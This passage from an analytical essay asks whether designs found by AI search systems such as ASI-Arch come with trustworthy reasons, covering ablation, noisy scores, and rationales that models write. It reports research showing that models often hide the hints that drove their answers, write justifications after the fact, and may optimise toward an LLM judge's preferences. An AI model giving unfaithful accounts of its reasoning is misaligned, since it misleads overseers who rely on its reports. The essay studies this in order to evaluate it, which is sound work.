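A possible objection to premise 3 is that a search does supply a reason for each feature of the design it returns. Biologists explain features in terms of selection, even though evolution has no designer. In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. By the same reasoning, if a search kept a new learning-rate schedule because it lowered the loss, then lowering the loss is the schedule's function.

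The explanation is correct but very general. It is like saying that the heart exists because it helped animals have more offspring, which is true of every organ that evolved by selection. A surgeon needs to know how the heart helped, which is by moving blood around the body. A search can select a schedule for its effect on the loss without anyone finding out how the schedule produces that effect. The schedule might prevent early overshooting, for example, or happen to suit one batch size.

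Some features have no function even in the general sense. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point about evolution in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Setting a dome on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, the mosaics fit the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect had included these spaces for decoration. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait of an animal, when some traits are only by-products of others.

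Searches can produce spandrels in a very simple way. Suppose the digit network has an accuracy of 96.0%, and the proposer changes two things in one step, the learning rate and the operation between the layers. The new candidate reaches 96.8%, so the search keeps both changes. If someone had tried all four combinations, the results might have been these (the numbers are invented):

| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
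|---|---|---|
| Old operation | 96.0% (the parent) | 97.0% (never tried) |
| New operation | 95.8% (never tried) | 96.8% (kept) |

The new operation makes the network slightly worse with either learning rate. It stays in the design because it was introduced together with a good change. Someone who later reads the design might assume the operation is there for a reason and copy it into other networks.

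Ablation would expose it, since putting back the old operation raises the accuracy to 97.0%. A search that changes one thing at a time and saves its lineage does some ablation as it runs, because each step compares a candidate with and without one change. But these comparisons can become outdated. A feature that helped at step 3 may do nothing by step 30 because later changes have made it redundant. The search may also never have tested the features that were already in the starting design.

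Premise 3 therefore needs to be a little weaker. A well-kept search record shows that a feature raised the score when the search adopted it, but not how it did so or whether the design still needs it.

### One changed line

Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch benchmark gives an agent a one-file program that trains a small language model. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may change almost anything in the file, including the model's shape, starting weights, optimizer settings and batch size. It may not change the data preparation or the evaluator, and each training run has the same time limit. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of training, so lower is better. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent called Greedy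 Opus 4.5 reached 0.968, which beat the best published score.

Now take a hypothetical agent on this benchmark that beats the reference score by changing one line. It replaces the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with another called focal loss. For each token, the two are

cross-entropy = −ln p

focal loss = −(1 − p)² ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (The exponent can take other values, but 2 is a common choice.) If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, its cross-entropy is 2.30 and its focal loss is 1.87, which is not very different. If it gave the right token 0.9, the figures are 0.105 and 0.001. Tokens that the model already predicts well almost drop out of the loss.

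Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced this formula in 2017 to solve a problem in programs that find objects in photographs. These programs check a great many places in each picture. Nearly all are empty background that is easy to recognise, and together these easy cases can outweigh the few that contain an object. Text also has easy cases, such as the last part of a long familiar name, so the same reason might apply to a language model.

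But focal loss distorts the predicted probabilities, which matters less for finding objects. Suppose that after a certain phrase one word follows 90% of the time and another word follows the other 10%. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts exactly those probabilities, while average focal loss is lowest when it predicts about 69% and 31%. A model that had learned to minimize focal loss perfectly would use about 0.65 bits on average to encode the next word, compared with 0.47 for one trained on cross-entropy. Focal loss should therefore do worse on the benchmark's measure if training goes on for long enough.

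It could still win a short run. Early in training the model is far from both of these end points, and putting more weight on hard tokens may speed up learning by more than the distortion costs. In that case the advantage would shrink as training continued and then reverse. This is a guess about the cause, and there are others. Before using the changed line in a long run, an engineer would want to know at least the following:

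1. Which formula produced the score. Focal loss is always smaller than cross-entropy, by a factor of four at p = 0.5. If the evaluation somehow used the new loss, the score would improve even though the predictions hadn't. The benchmark keeps its evaluation code outside the agent's file, but the evaluator works by running that file, so it is worth checking.
2. Whether the gain is larger than the difference between two runs of the same program with different random seeds.
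3. Whether the agent had changed anything else by the time it recorded the score.
4. Whether cross-entropy would do just as well with another learning rate. At p = 0.9, the derivatives of focal loss are about 35 times smaller than those of cross-entropy, so part of its effect may simply be that of smaller steps.
5. How the gap between the two losses changes as training gets longer, and whether it closes.
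6. What people will do with the model's probabilities. A chatbot that picks its words at random according to these probabilities would choose the rarer word 31% of the time instead of 10%. The digit network only reports its highest score, and 69% is still the highest, so there the distortion would do no harm.

The engineer cannot answer any of these questions from the score. The published reason for focal loss helps with the fourth and fifth, because it explains what the formula does to easy examples. It also shows that Lin and colleagues designed the formula for a different kind of task, so it may not suit the engineer's.

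### What it costs to rebuild the reasons

The focal-loss example counts to some extent against premise 4. Two short formulas and some arithmetic were enough to find the most worrying consequence of the change, and nobody had to ask the agent. The second and fourth questions need experiments, but these are quick to run on the benchmark. Two losses, five learning rates and three random seeds make 30 runs, which would take two and a half hours on one machine if each took five minutes.

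Reconstruction was easy here partly because people had already invented and studied focal loss. Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched for new losses. The search as a whole had a clear rationale, since people normally train image classifiers on cross-entropy but compare them by accuracy, and another loss might suit that goal better. The search evolved formulas by mutation and scored them with a stand-in that took less compute than training a large network. The resulting formulas therefore had no rationale like the one Lin and colleagues could give for focal loss.

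Morgan and Hougen dealt with this by testing the finalists on several other architectures and datasets, and with different ways of altering the training images. Three of the losses had a higher average test accuracy than cross-entropy in most experiments. Such testing is a good way to learn when a loss can be reused without learning why it works, much as doctors did with aspirin. It is less useful to someone whose network resembles none of those tested. Since the new losses did not beat cross-entropy every time, a user would also want to predict the exceptions, which requires some idea of why they occur.

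Testing becomes much more expensive as models grow. Pepe and colleagues also had agents search for architectures using candidates with millions of weights, then scaled the best designs up to 350 million, one billion and three billion. At one billion weights, the 14 resulting architectures consistently did better than Llama 3.2, a Meta language model with a human-designed architecture. A gain that holds after such a large increase in size is much better evidence than a win among small candidates. Whether it would hold after another hundredfold increase is unknown, and finding out by testing alone would mean training at least one very expensive model, or two for a fair comparison.

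The number of changes also matters. If a found recipe differs from the old one in ten places, removing each change in turn takes ten runs. Those runs can miss that two changes only work together, or that either can replace the other. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. That is about three and a half days at five minutes per run, but no company would do it with full-size runs of a leading model.

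Premise 4 is therefore weak for a single short change that people can test on small models, and fairly strong for a recipe with many unfamiliar parts meant for a very large run. A designer who has a reason for a change at least has some idea which test to run first. With focal loss, the calculation suggests that the length of training matters, so the engineer could start by continuing the benchmark run for ten times as long and checking whether cross-entropy catches up. An engineer with only the score would have no particular reason to try that before trying a larger model, different text or another optimizer.

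## Whether the reasons an AI designer writes down can be relied on

Many recent searches return a written explanation of each design as well as a score, because the language model that proposes the designs also explains them as it goes. *LabBook* (2026) lists several such searches. Evolution of Heuristics stores each candidate as a "thought" in ordinary language together with the code that carries it out, and ReEvo adds written reflections to guide later changes. These texts look like the design rationale that older searches lacked, but their value depends on how the model came to write them and whether anyone has checked them.

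### How ASI-Arch writes its reasons

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published both the results of ASI-Arch, an AI designer, and the prompts that make it write its reasons. They used it to design new forms of linear attention. In standard attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention model. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on small networks, and 105 of the designs beat DeltaNet in a larger test.

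Language models carry out most of the process, divided into three roles. The Researcher reads summaries of earlier designs and notes from published papers, then writes the code for a new architecture and a "motivation" that explains it. The Engineer trains and scores the architecture, and a debugging agent repairs code that crashes. The Analyzer writes an explanation of the outcome, which goes into a shared memory for the Researcher to use.

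The Researcher writes the motivation and the code in a single pass. Xu and colleagues chose this because a separate programmer, working only from a description, tends to produce code that drifts from it. This choice is sensible and makes the motivation more likely to describe the code correctly. But the prompt requires the model to read the existing code, implement its changes, and "only then provide the motivation", so the model writes its justification for the design after implementing it.

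A design's written motivation affects whether the system trains it. Before training, the system compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones, and a language model judges whether the idea is new. If it isn't, the Researcher has to try again and explain how its next design differs from the repeated pattern. This check rewards explanations that sound new, so two nearly identical designs could pass if their motivations differed enough. Some of the 105 final designs share a name and closely resemble each other.

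After repairs, the code that finally trains may also no longer fit the original motivation. Xu and colleagues instruct the debugging agent to preserve the design's intent, but it may replace a slow operation with a faster one. They do instruct the Analyzer to look for mismatches between the motivation and the code.

### Explaining results without controlled runs

The Analyzer receives the design's scores, code and motivation, along with the results of its parent and siblings (other designs derived from the same parent). It compares relatives that differ in only a few components and infers what each component contributed. Xu and colleagues describe this as "approximating an ablation study without requiring additional controlled runs". This saves a great deal of computing power, but a poor comparison can lead to a wrong inference.

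The effects of two changes are hard to separate when a design introduces them together, as in FusionGatedFIRNet, which had the highest average score of the five designs tested at the largest size. A linear-attention layer can send information along several paths, such as one for nearby words and one for the whole text, and gates set how much of each to use. FusionGatedFIRNet lets each gate open independently, whereas in other designs the gates share a fixed total. It also adds a setting that adjusts how long one path retains information. Comparing it with a related design that had neither feature could not show how much each contributed. The same problem arose with the digit network, whose learning rate and operation changed in the same step. Such cases are probably common, because the Researcher is prompted for bold changes rather than tweaks.

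The other difficulty is noise in the benchmark scores. At the exploration stage, the system tests each network on 500 questions per benchmark. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing gets 50%, DeltaNet scored 50.4% and a variant called Gated DeltaNet scored 45.6%. Two networks that guessed at random would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The Analyzer receives both scores in its prompt as a reference, along with an instruction to give precise mechanisms behind both improvements and losses. A language model could easily attribute the 4.8-point gap to the gating when neither network can do the task at all.

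The prompt also includes instructions to give evidence, avoid speculation and check whether similar changes had consistent effects in related experiments. This last check is valuable because if ten pairs of related designs differ in the same feature, and the design with it performs better in nine of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. The Analyzer's conclusions are therefore more credible for gates, which appear in many designs, than for a mechanism that the search tried once.

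### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues also studied whether the components of the designs came from human papers, which the system had condensed into about 150 notes, from the system's own earlier experiments, or from the model's own ideas.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

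A language model classified the ideas, so the percentages depend on its judgement. The classification was also hard, because a note from a paper and an analysis of an earlier run can both recommend gating, and a model that had read both might have proposed gating without either. The "invention" label is especially doubtful, since the proposer may have learned an idea from papers in its training data that were not among the 150 notes.

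If the figures are roughly right, an engineer can look up the paper behind about half of the components and read why the idea helped there, as with focal loss. The best designs take a larger share of their ideas from earlier experiments than designs overall do. This is less reassuring, because the reasons for those ideas come largely from the Analyzer's uncontrolled comparisons. The difference is also somewhat uncertain. A separate count found about three components per motivation, which would mean about 300 components in the 105 best designs and a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The fall in the share from human papers could easily be chance. The rise in the share from experiments is harder to dismiss as chance, though designs that share ancestors are not independent evidence.

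### Cause, explanation or story

A stated reason can be the cause of a proposal, a true account of why the design works, or merely a plausible story. Suppose a model proposes independent gates and writes that they let the nearby and whole-text paths stay open at the same time. It may actually have proposed them because of a retrieved note in which such gates did well. The design may work for a third reason, perhaps because the gates let a stronger signal through. The written reason would then be plausible, but it would explain neither why the model proposed the design nor why the design works.

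*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a simple notation for the question of cause. A model reads a prompt P, writes out reasoning C and gives an answer A. If the reasoning matters, the influence runs

P → C → A

but there may also be a shortcut, P → A, in which case the reasoning can look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it. For a motivation M that the model writes after a design D, the order is P → D → M. M cannot have caused D, though both may reflect reasoning that came before them. One of the two models that ASI-Arch used as proposers, OpenAI's o3, does reason at length before it answers, but the motivation is a separate text.

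*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) makes this point about an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes words, gives its rationale afterwards and receives a rank from the evaluator. A rationale can still affect later proposals, because the model sees it when modifying the earlier proposal. To measure that effect, the study replayed 754 recorded steps with the genuine rationale, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length or nothing. The genuine rationale did not lead to better ranks. This result applies only to this search, and it leaves open whether rationales help human readers or whether a reason written before a proposal can guide it.

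For someone who wants to reuse a design, whether the stated reason is true matters more than whether it led the model to propose the design. Parnas and Clements recommended writing rationales after the fact, and a correct rationale is useful even if the model wrote it after choosing the design. What led to the proposal matters more to people who want to predict what the model will do next, or to learn whether it tends to make a particular mistake, such as copying whatever won the previous round. It also matters indirectly to someone reusing a design, because a model's record of good choices is evidence that its stated reasons are sound only if those reasons drove the choices.

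### Does a model's reasoning show what drove its answer?

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Many experiments test this with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the findings of Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

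A proposer sees many hints, including the parent's score, the names of earlier winners and the wording of its instructions. If models treat these as they treat hints in a quiz, the motivation they write will often omit the hint that influenced the proposal. But a model can use a hint without any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by METR's Sydney Von Arx (both 2025), which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a chain of thought and checks whether the rest of the answer follows them. It likewise links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

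Designing an architecture involves both kinds of task. A model may have to work out in writing whether its arrays have matching shapes or whether the amount of computation grows too fast, and that text is likely to be faithful. But it may not need written reasoning to decide to try gates. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that a chain of thought can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer. The written reasoning may therefore be worst at explaining the choice of mechanism, which is what an engineer most wants explained. This extrapolates from quiz questions and similar tasks, and nobody seems to have measured it for architecture design.

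The reliability of a design record also depends on which text people save. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines open-weight reasoning models whose thinking text diverges from their answers. An AI designer's written motivation is part of its answer, so it may diverge from the thinking text too. Saving both would improve the record with little effort, though it would not guarantee a true account.

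*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, and reports that models' explanations do help. The two views are compatible, because an explanation can omit a hint and still help predict how the model will answer the next question.

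*Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes altering the factors cited as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A search could apply a similar standard to its proposer. Suppose the proposer writes that it chose independent gates because the parent did badly on tasks that depend on nearby words. Someone could edit the record so that the parent did well on those tasks, then ask the model for a new design. If it proposes independent gates in 18 of 50 attempts with the original record and in 17 of 50 with the edited one, poor scores on those tasks were probably not the reason. The test has to be repeated because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, a model can respond differently to identical inputs. It takes little compute because nobody has to train the proposed networks.

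### The proposer's own weights

Even a complete and honest record would leave part of the choice unexplained, because the proposer is itself a neural network. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, write the proposal step as

x ~ q(· | P, S)

where x is the new program, P is the prompt, S is the set of parent programs, and q gives the probability that the language model will write each possible program. In principle the search space includes every program that runs. In practice, they point out, the model restricts the search to a smaller set of programs that it has learned to regard as plausible.

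Nobody can list that set, because it is implicit in the model's weights. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing some design d′, then 1,773 attempts have less than a 0.2% chance of producing it. The search will almost certainly never score d′, even though no person decided to leave it out. Explaining why the search chose d* rather than d′ then means explaining why the model is so unlikely to write d′, so the opacity of the model's weights becomes part of the opacity of the design process.

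Random mutation is easier to understand than a language model's choices because people know its probabilities exactly. If a mutation replaces one of five learning rates with another, each of the other four has a 1/4 chance of being chosen. A language model's probabilities depend on billions of weights and on training data that the people running the search may never have seen.

Leleu and colleagues try to make explicit how the process chooses which programs to modify. A language model labels each program with the concepts it uses, arranged in a tree from general to specific. The search then compares how common those concepts are among high-scoring and low-scoring programs. In a simplified version with a single concept, if the concept appears in 60% of the high-scoring programs and 20% of the low-scoring ones, programs that use it get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which makes them more likely to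 be chosen for modification.

This gives a reason that anyone can check by counting. On the mathematical problems tested, it also improved the search, mostly by learning which concepts to avoid. But the language model assigns the labels after writing the program, and a concept can be common in good programs because it tends to occur alongside something else that helps. The final step, from parent program to new program, still happens inside the model.

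### How to test a stated reason

None of this makes a written reason useless. It can be treated as a hypothesis about the design, and people can test a hypothesis without knowing where it came from. The independent gates are a convenient example. Suppose two paths each receive a gate score of 2. Under competition, a function called softmax divides a total of 1 between them, so each gate opens to 0.5. An independent gate with the same score opens to

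1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

Each path can now contribute more without taking anything from the other. But the total has also risen from 1 to 1.76, so the improvement might come simply from a stronger signal. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If ending the competition helps | If the stronger signal helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the run | Gains mostly on tokens where both gates are wide open | Gains on other tokens as well |
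| Ablation: restore softmax and multiply its output by 1.76 | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Changed conditions: train on text where only the last few words matter | The gain disappears | The gain remains |

The prediction has to come before the result, since a language model can explain almost any result afterwards. It also has to be specific, because a prediction like "better use of context" would fit nearly every improvement in the scores. The ablation has to remove what matters under the stated reason while keeping what matters under the rival explanation. Restoring softmax would remove both, so either explanation would pass.

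Changing the conditions is perhaps the most informative test for reuse. A useful reason identifies conditions under which the new design should gain almost nothing over the old one. In text where only the last few words matter, the network doesn't need the whole-text path and loses nothing by relying entirely on the nearby path. If the new gates still help there, the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar test to a model's account of its own answers. The model proposes an edit to the input that should change its prediction, and the test is whether the prediction changes.

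Xu and colleagues took a step in this direction. Their system condensed patterns from the 105 best designs into general rules, then used the rules to modify three other kinds of model. All three improved, one by about two percentage points and the others by much less. This suggests that some of the rules, especially those about routing and gating, apply beyond DeltaNet. However, Xu and colleagues report a selected variant for each kind of model and explained the smaller gains only after seeing them. In a stricter test, they would have named beforehand a kind of model that the rules should not help.

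### An agent that had to predict first

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model, GLM-4.7, search for an algorithm that finds short recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins bind. When Smith only told the model to follow the scientific method, it tended to write its hypothesis after the fact, skip the prediction or explain away surprises. He therefore made each step mandatory. Before writing code, the agent had to record a hypothesis and a numerical range for the expected score. On its next turn, it had to compare that range with the actual result and explain any difference.

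The search produced an algorithm that beat a standard tool on a benchmark of 132 proteins. Smith then ran ten versions of the system ten times each to find out which parts had helped. For comparison, he calculated that the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model would score about 0.846 on average. After 15 rounds, the full system averaged 0.794, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens as the 15 independent attempts. The version without predictions averaged 0.843. The best version scored 0.890 and gave the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt.

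In the five versions that kept the predictions, the result fell within the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. In four of them, most of the misses were below the range, so the agent was usually too optimistic. Its predictions did not improve during a run. They were least accurate in the version that didn't have to compare old predictions with results, yet that version scored well, at 0.854. The accuracy of the agent's predictions seems to have had little to do with whether it found good algorithms.

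A hit rate is hard to interpret on its own, since an agent can raise it by predicting wider ranges. A hypothesis can also be right about why a change helps but wrong about how much. But the agent was consistently optimistic, and the improvements it expected often didn't occur, which is a reason for caution when reading a motivation written before the run.

Smith concludes that such agents do not reason their way to new knowledge. He argues that they sample what training has placed in their weights, and selection then picks among the results. If so, the hypotheses are mostly commentary, and good designs come from a part of the process that nobody can read. His evidence partly supports this, for one model on one task. Repeated revision did help the minimal version, which clearly beat independent attempts on the score it was optimizing, but that advantage disappeared on a separate benchmark.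 With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more between two versions, so it shows that predictions brought no visible benefit but cannot show that they did harm.

The experiment also measured how written reasons affect the search, but an engineer wants to know how they help people. A failed prediction can help by exposing a bad reason before anyone relies on it. In one case, the agent expected a more flexible pattern width to improve its results for a protein called CTCF by 0.01 to 0.02, but they fell by 0.03. It then attributed the drop to the scoring function's penalty on long patterns. That explanation may be correct, but the agent wrote it after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested with its own prediction and run.

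## How a found design depends on the search space and the evaluator

Even when a search gives no reasons, its set-up offers some information about the design it returns. An ideal search would return

d* = argmax E(d), over all d in A

which means the design in the search space A that gets the highest score from the evaluator E. A real search scores only some of the designs in A, so its result supports a weaker claim, that d* is the best design found in A under E. That is different from saying that d* is good. The best of the 240 digit networks might read 97.1% of pictures correctly, but networks that examine a picture in small patches usually get above 99%, and none of the 240 works that way. A search can also miss the best design in A and still return one that is good enough. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, draws a similar line for AI systems that write programs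 or proofs. A candidate that passes its test meets the stated constraints, but passing doesn't automatically explain how it works.

It helps to split the score into three parts:

E(d) = V(d) + b(d) + ε

V(d) is how well the design serves the purpose people have in mind, b(d) is whatever else the evaluator consistently rewards or penalises, and ε is luck in one test. A search maximises the sum, so the winner, d*, tends to be high on all three. Someone who wants to reuse d* would want to know how much of its score came from V(d*), and whether a better design lay outside A.

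### Random designs from a good space

In many early architecture searches, people fixed the network's overall layout, so the search space contained only designs for a cell, a small building block that the layout repeats. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked cell designs at random and stopped the poor runs early. Their best network misclassified 2.85% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The published figure for ENAS, a leading method that trains a second network to propose designs, was 2.89%. Another method, DARTS, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

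Random sampling draws a single design from the search space and returns it, so its expected score is the average of the space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes it from random search, which keeps the best of its candidates. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling, the much weaker baseline. For each method, they trained eight designs it had found and eight random ones from the same space, using the same training procedure, on each of five image datasets. The results ranged from 2.9% better than the random average to 3.4% worse, and most differences were close to zero. On CIFAR-10, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the simplest training procedure to the most elaborate one improved it by more than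 three.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and even the worst reached 96.18%. A deliberately poor list of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues think the hand-designed structure around the operations accounts for most of the accuracy. In a space like this, it hardly matters which design the search chooses. The network performs well mainly because of the space, and the people who built the space may be able to explain why it works.

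According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search often matches or beats more structured methods at a fixed budget, because performance typically depends on only a few of the settings. But no search can do better than the best design in its space. Researchers have trained every architecture in a small space called NAS-Bench-201, so they know its best score, which is 47.31% on a set of tiny images in 120 categories. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 44.57% for a random search of 500 designs in that space. The paper's own system, also using 500 designs, exceeded the small space's best score by searching a much wider space under the same limits on network size, reaching 53.20%.

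### The space when a language model proposes

The instructions that Xu and colleagues give the model in ASI-Arch exclude many designs, although they describe the system as free of a fixed search space. Computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. The layer's inputs and outputs must keep their form, the network's width must stay the same, and new features must work with default settings. An automated monitor also stops any training run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline. Each new design modifies one of the ten best so far, so the whole search builds on its starting point, DeltaNet.

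The language model's tendencies narrow the search further, and Yoshimura and colleagues measured some of this effect. They started from a small image network that reached 24.21% accuracy after one pass through the training data. Each version of their search then used the language model Qwen3-8B to produce 100 architectures.

| How the search made its changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrote the network's code freely | 28.62% |
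| The model chose from a fixed set of edits | 33.44% |
| Rules set the general direction and the model filled in the details | 36.18% |
| As above, also repeating and favouring kinds of edit that had worked | 40.78% |

Free rewriting often led back to familiar patterns, so the version with the fewest formal restrictions seems to have explored the least. The designs got better as the model had less to decide, but Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same freedom. The results also depended on which components the search could use. The full system, with about 1,400 components that it had collected from existing code, reached 40.78%. With only basic components and those of the starting network, it reached 33.21%.

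The wording of the prompt can change the outcome too. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a q × q grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out on the order of q log q points. The team then mentioned in the prompt that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible when q is a square number. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out some fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the full figure. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million. The hint evidently made the model much more likely to write certain programs, although it added none to the search space. Someone who saw only the final program would not know that it depended on the hint.

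This makes it hard to credit a result to the search itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found simple methods competitive with elaborate evolutionary ones in several domains, and warns that an apparent improvement can come from domain knowledge in the set-up. But selection does sometimes contribute. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that manage mobile networks. Every method had the same language model, task prompt and evaluator, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving as it used more of its proposals, while repeatedly asking the model gained little after the first few answers.

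### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search tries 1,773 designs, as ASI-Arch did, and all of them are equally good. Each measured score differs from the true value μ by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points:

Sᵢ = μ + 0.3 zᵢ

where each zᵢ is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. About one draw in 1,800 exceeds 3.26, so the highest of 1,773 will often lie beyond that, and on average it is about 3.4. The winner therefore appears to be 0.3 × 3.4 ≈ 1.0 points better than a typical design, although it is no better at all. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be about 0.5 points with ten designs and 0.75 with a hundred.

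On a fresh test, the winner scores μ + 0.3 z′. Because z′ did not affect the selection, its average is zero, and the apparent gain disappears in expectation.

If the designs really differ, only part of the gain disappears. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the winner appears to be 3.4 × 0.5 = 1.7 points above average. On average, 0.4² / 0.5² = 64% of this gain is real, or about 1.1 points. Picking the design with the highest score is still the right choice, but the score exaggerates how good that design is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

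Testing a design on new questions removes luck in the questions, but only a new training run removes luck in the starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice, with different random seeds. The accuracies changed by only 0.13 percentage points on average, but the designs scored so close together that a pair kept its order only about 74% of the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, the seed accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variance in scores among random designs. The best of the 214 designs scored 97.56% and would probably score about 97.4% if retrained.

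ASI-Arch's designs were selected over several rounds of training, so this calculation, which covers picking the winner of one noisy round, doesn't explain its results. Luck in one round doesn't improve a design's score in the next. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet in small networks of 20 million weights and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and kept 105. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights, on fifteen times as much text.

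The ranking of the designs changed a lot between the first two rounds. HyenaMAFR had the best test score at the small size, 4.09 points ahead of the human-designed Gated DeltaNet, but was only 1.28 points ahead at the medium size. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter went from 0.43 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet to 2.48, the best score of the second round. Some of this change is probably noise and some may be a real effect of size, but one training run at each size isn't enough to tell them apart.

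### Luck in where a search goes

Chance also affects which designs a search tries. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs of FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, found its best-known result, a large set of points with no three in a line. At that rate, a team that made ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it. The set's size is exact, so testing it again can't make it smaller. But the search returned this set rather than another partly because one run happened to go in a fruitful direction.

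Most publications on this kind of search report one run, or perhaps three. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports forty runs of each of three search strategies on five tasks, with 200 steps per run and the same language model throughout. In the Cloudcast task, a program plans cheap transfers of data to many destinations. The scores below are in thousandths, and higher is better.

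| Strategy | Average single run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a team that can do only one run, but the best for a team that can do forty. Its results presumably vary more between runs, which lowers a typical result but raises the best one. The Cloudcast evaluator gives the same program the same score every time, so the best program is better at the task as scored, and its high score is not an example of the optimizer's curse. Oved and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting how the result depends on both the number of runs and their length.

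Xu and colleagues repeated the ASI-Arch process twice with a different language model and 120 results per run. The best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, and scores rose similarly over both runs. This is good evidence that the process reliably makes progress. The scores don't show whether the two runs produced similar designs, which would matter more to someone asking why a particular gate is there. Independent searches in the RLDISCOVER project did find the same mechanisms.

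### What ASI-Arch's score rewards

ASI-Arch ranks its candidates by

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

The two Δ terms are a design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark scores, and σ is an S-shaped function that compresses each into a number between 0 and 1. J is based on a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. The rating s runs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, and J = (s − 1)/9.

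One extra mark therefore adds 1/27, or about 0.037, to fitness. Near the top of the S-curve, even a large improvement in the measured results adds less than that. A design whose benchmark term rises from 0.90 to 0.95 gains only 0.017, about as much as from half a mark. Xu and colleagues report that after some 900 designs the measured terms had begun to flatten in this way and the judge's relative influence grew. They intended this, so that no single metric would dominate the search. The judge's marks kept rising throughout the run, which could mean that the designs became more elegant or that the search got better at producing what this particular judge scores highly. A late design may have beaten its rival because of a preference stored in the judge's weights.

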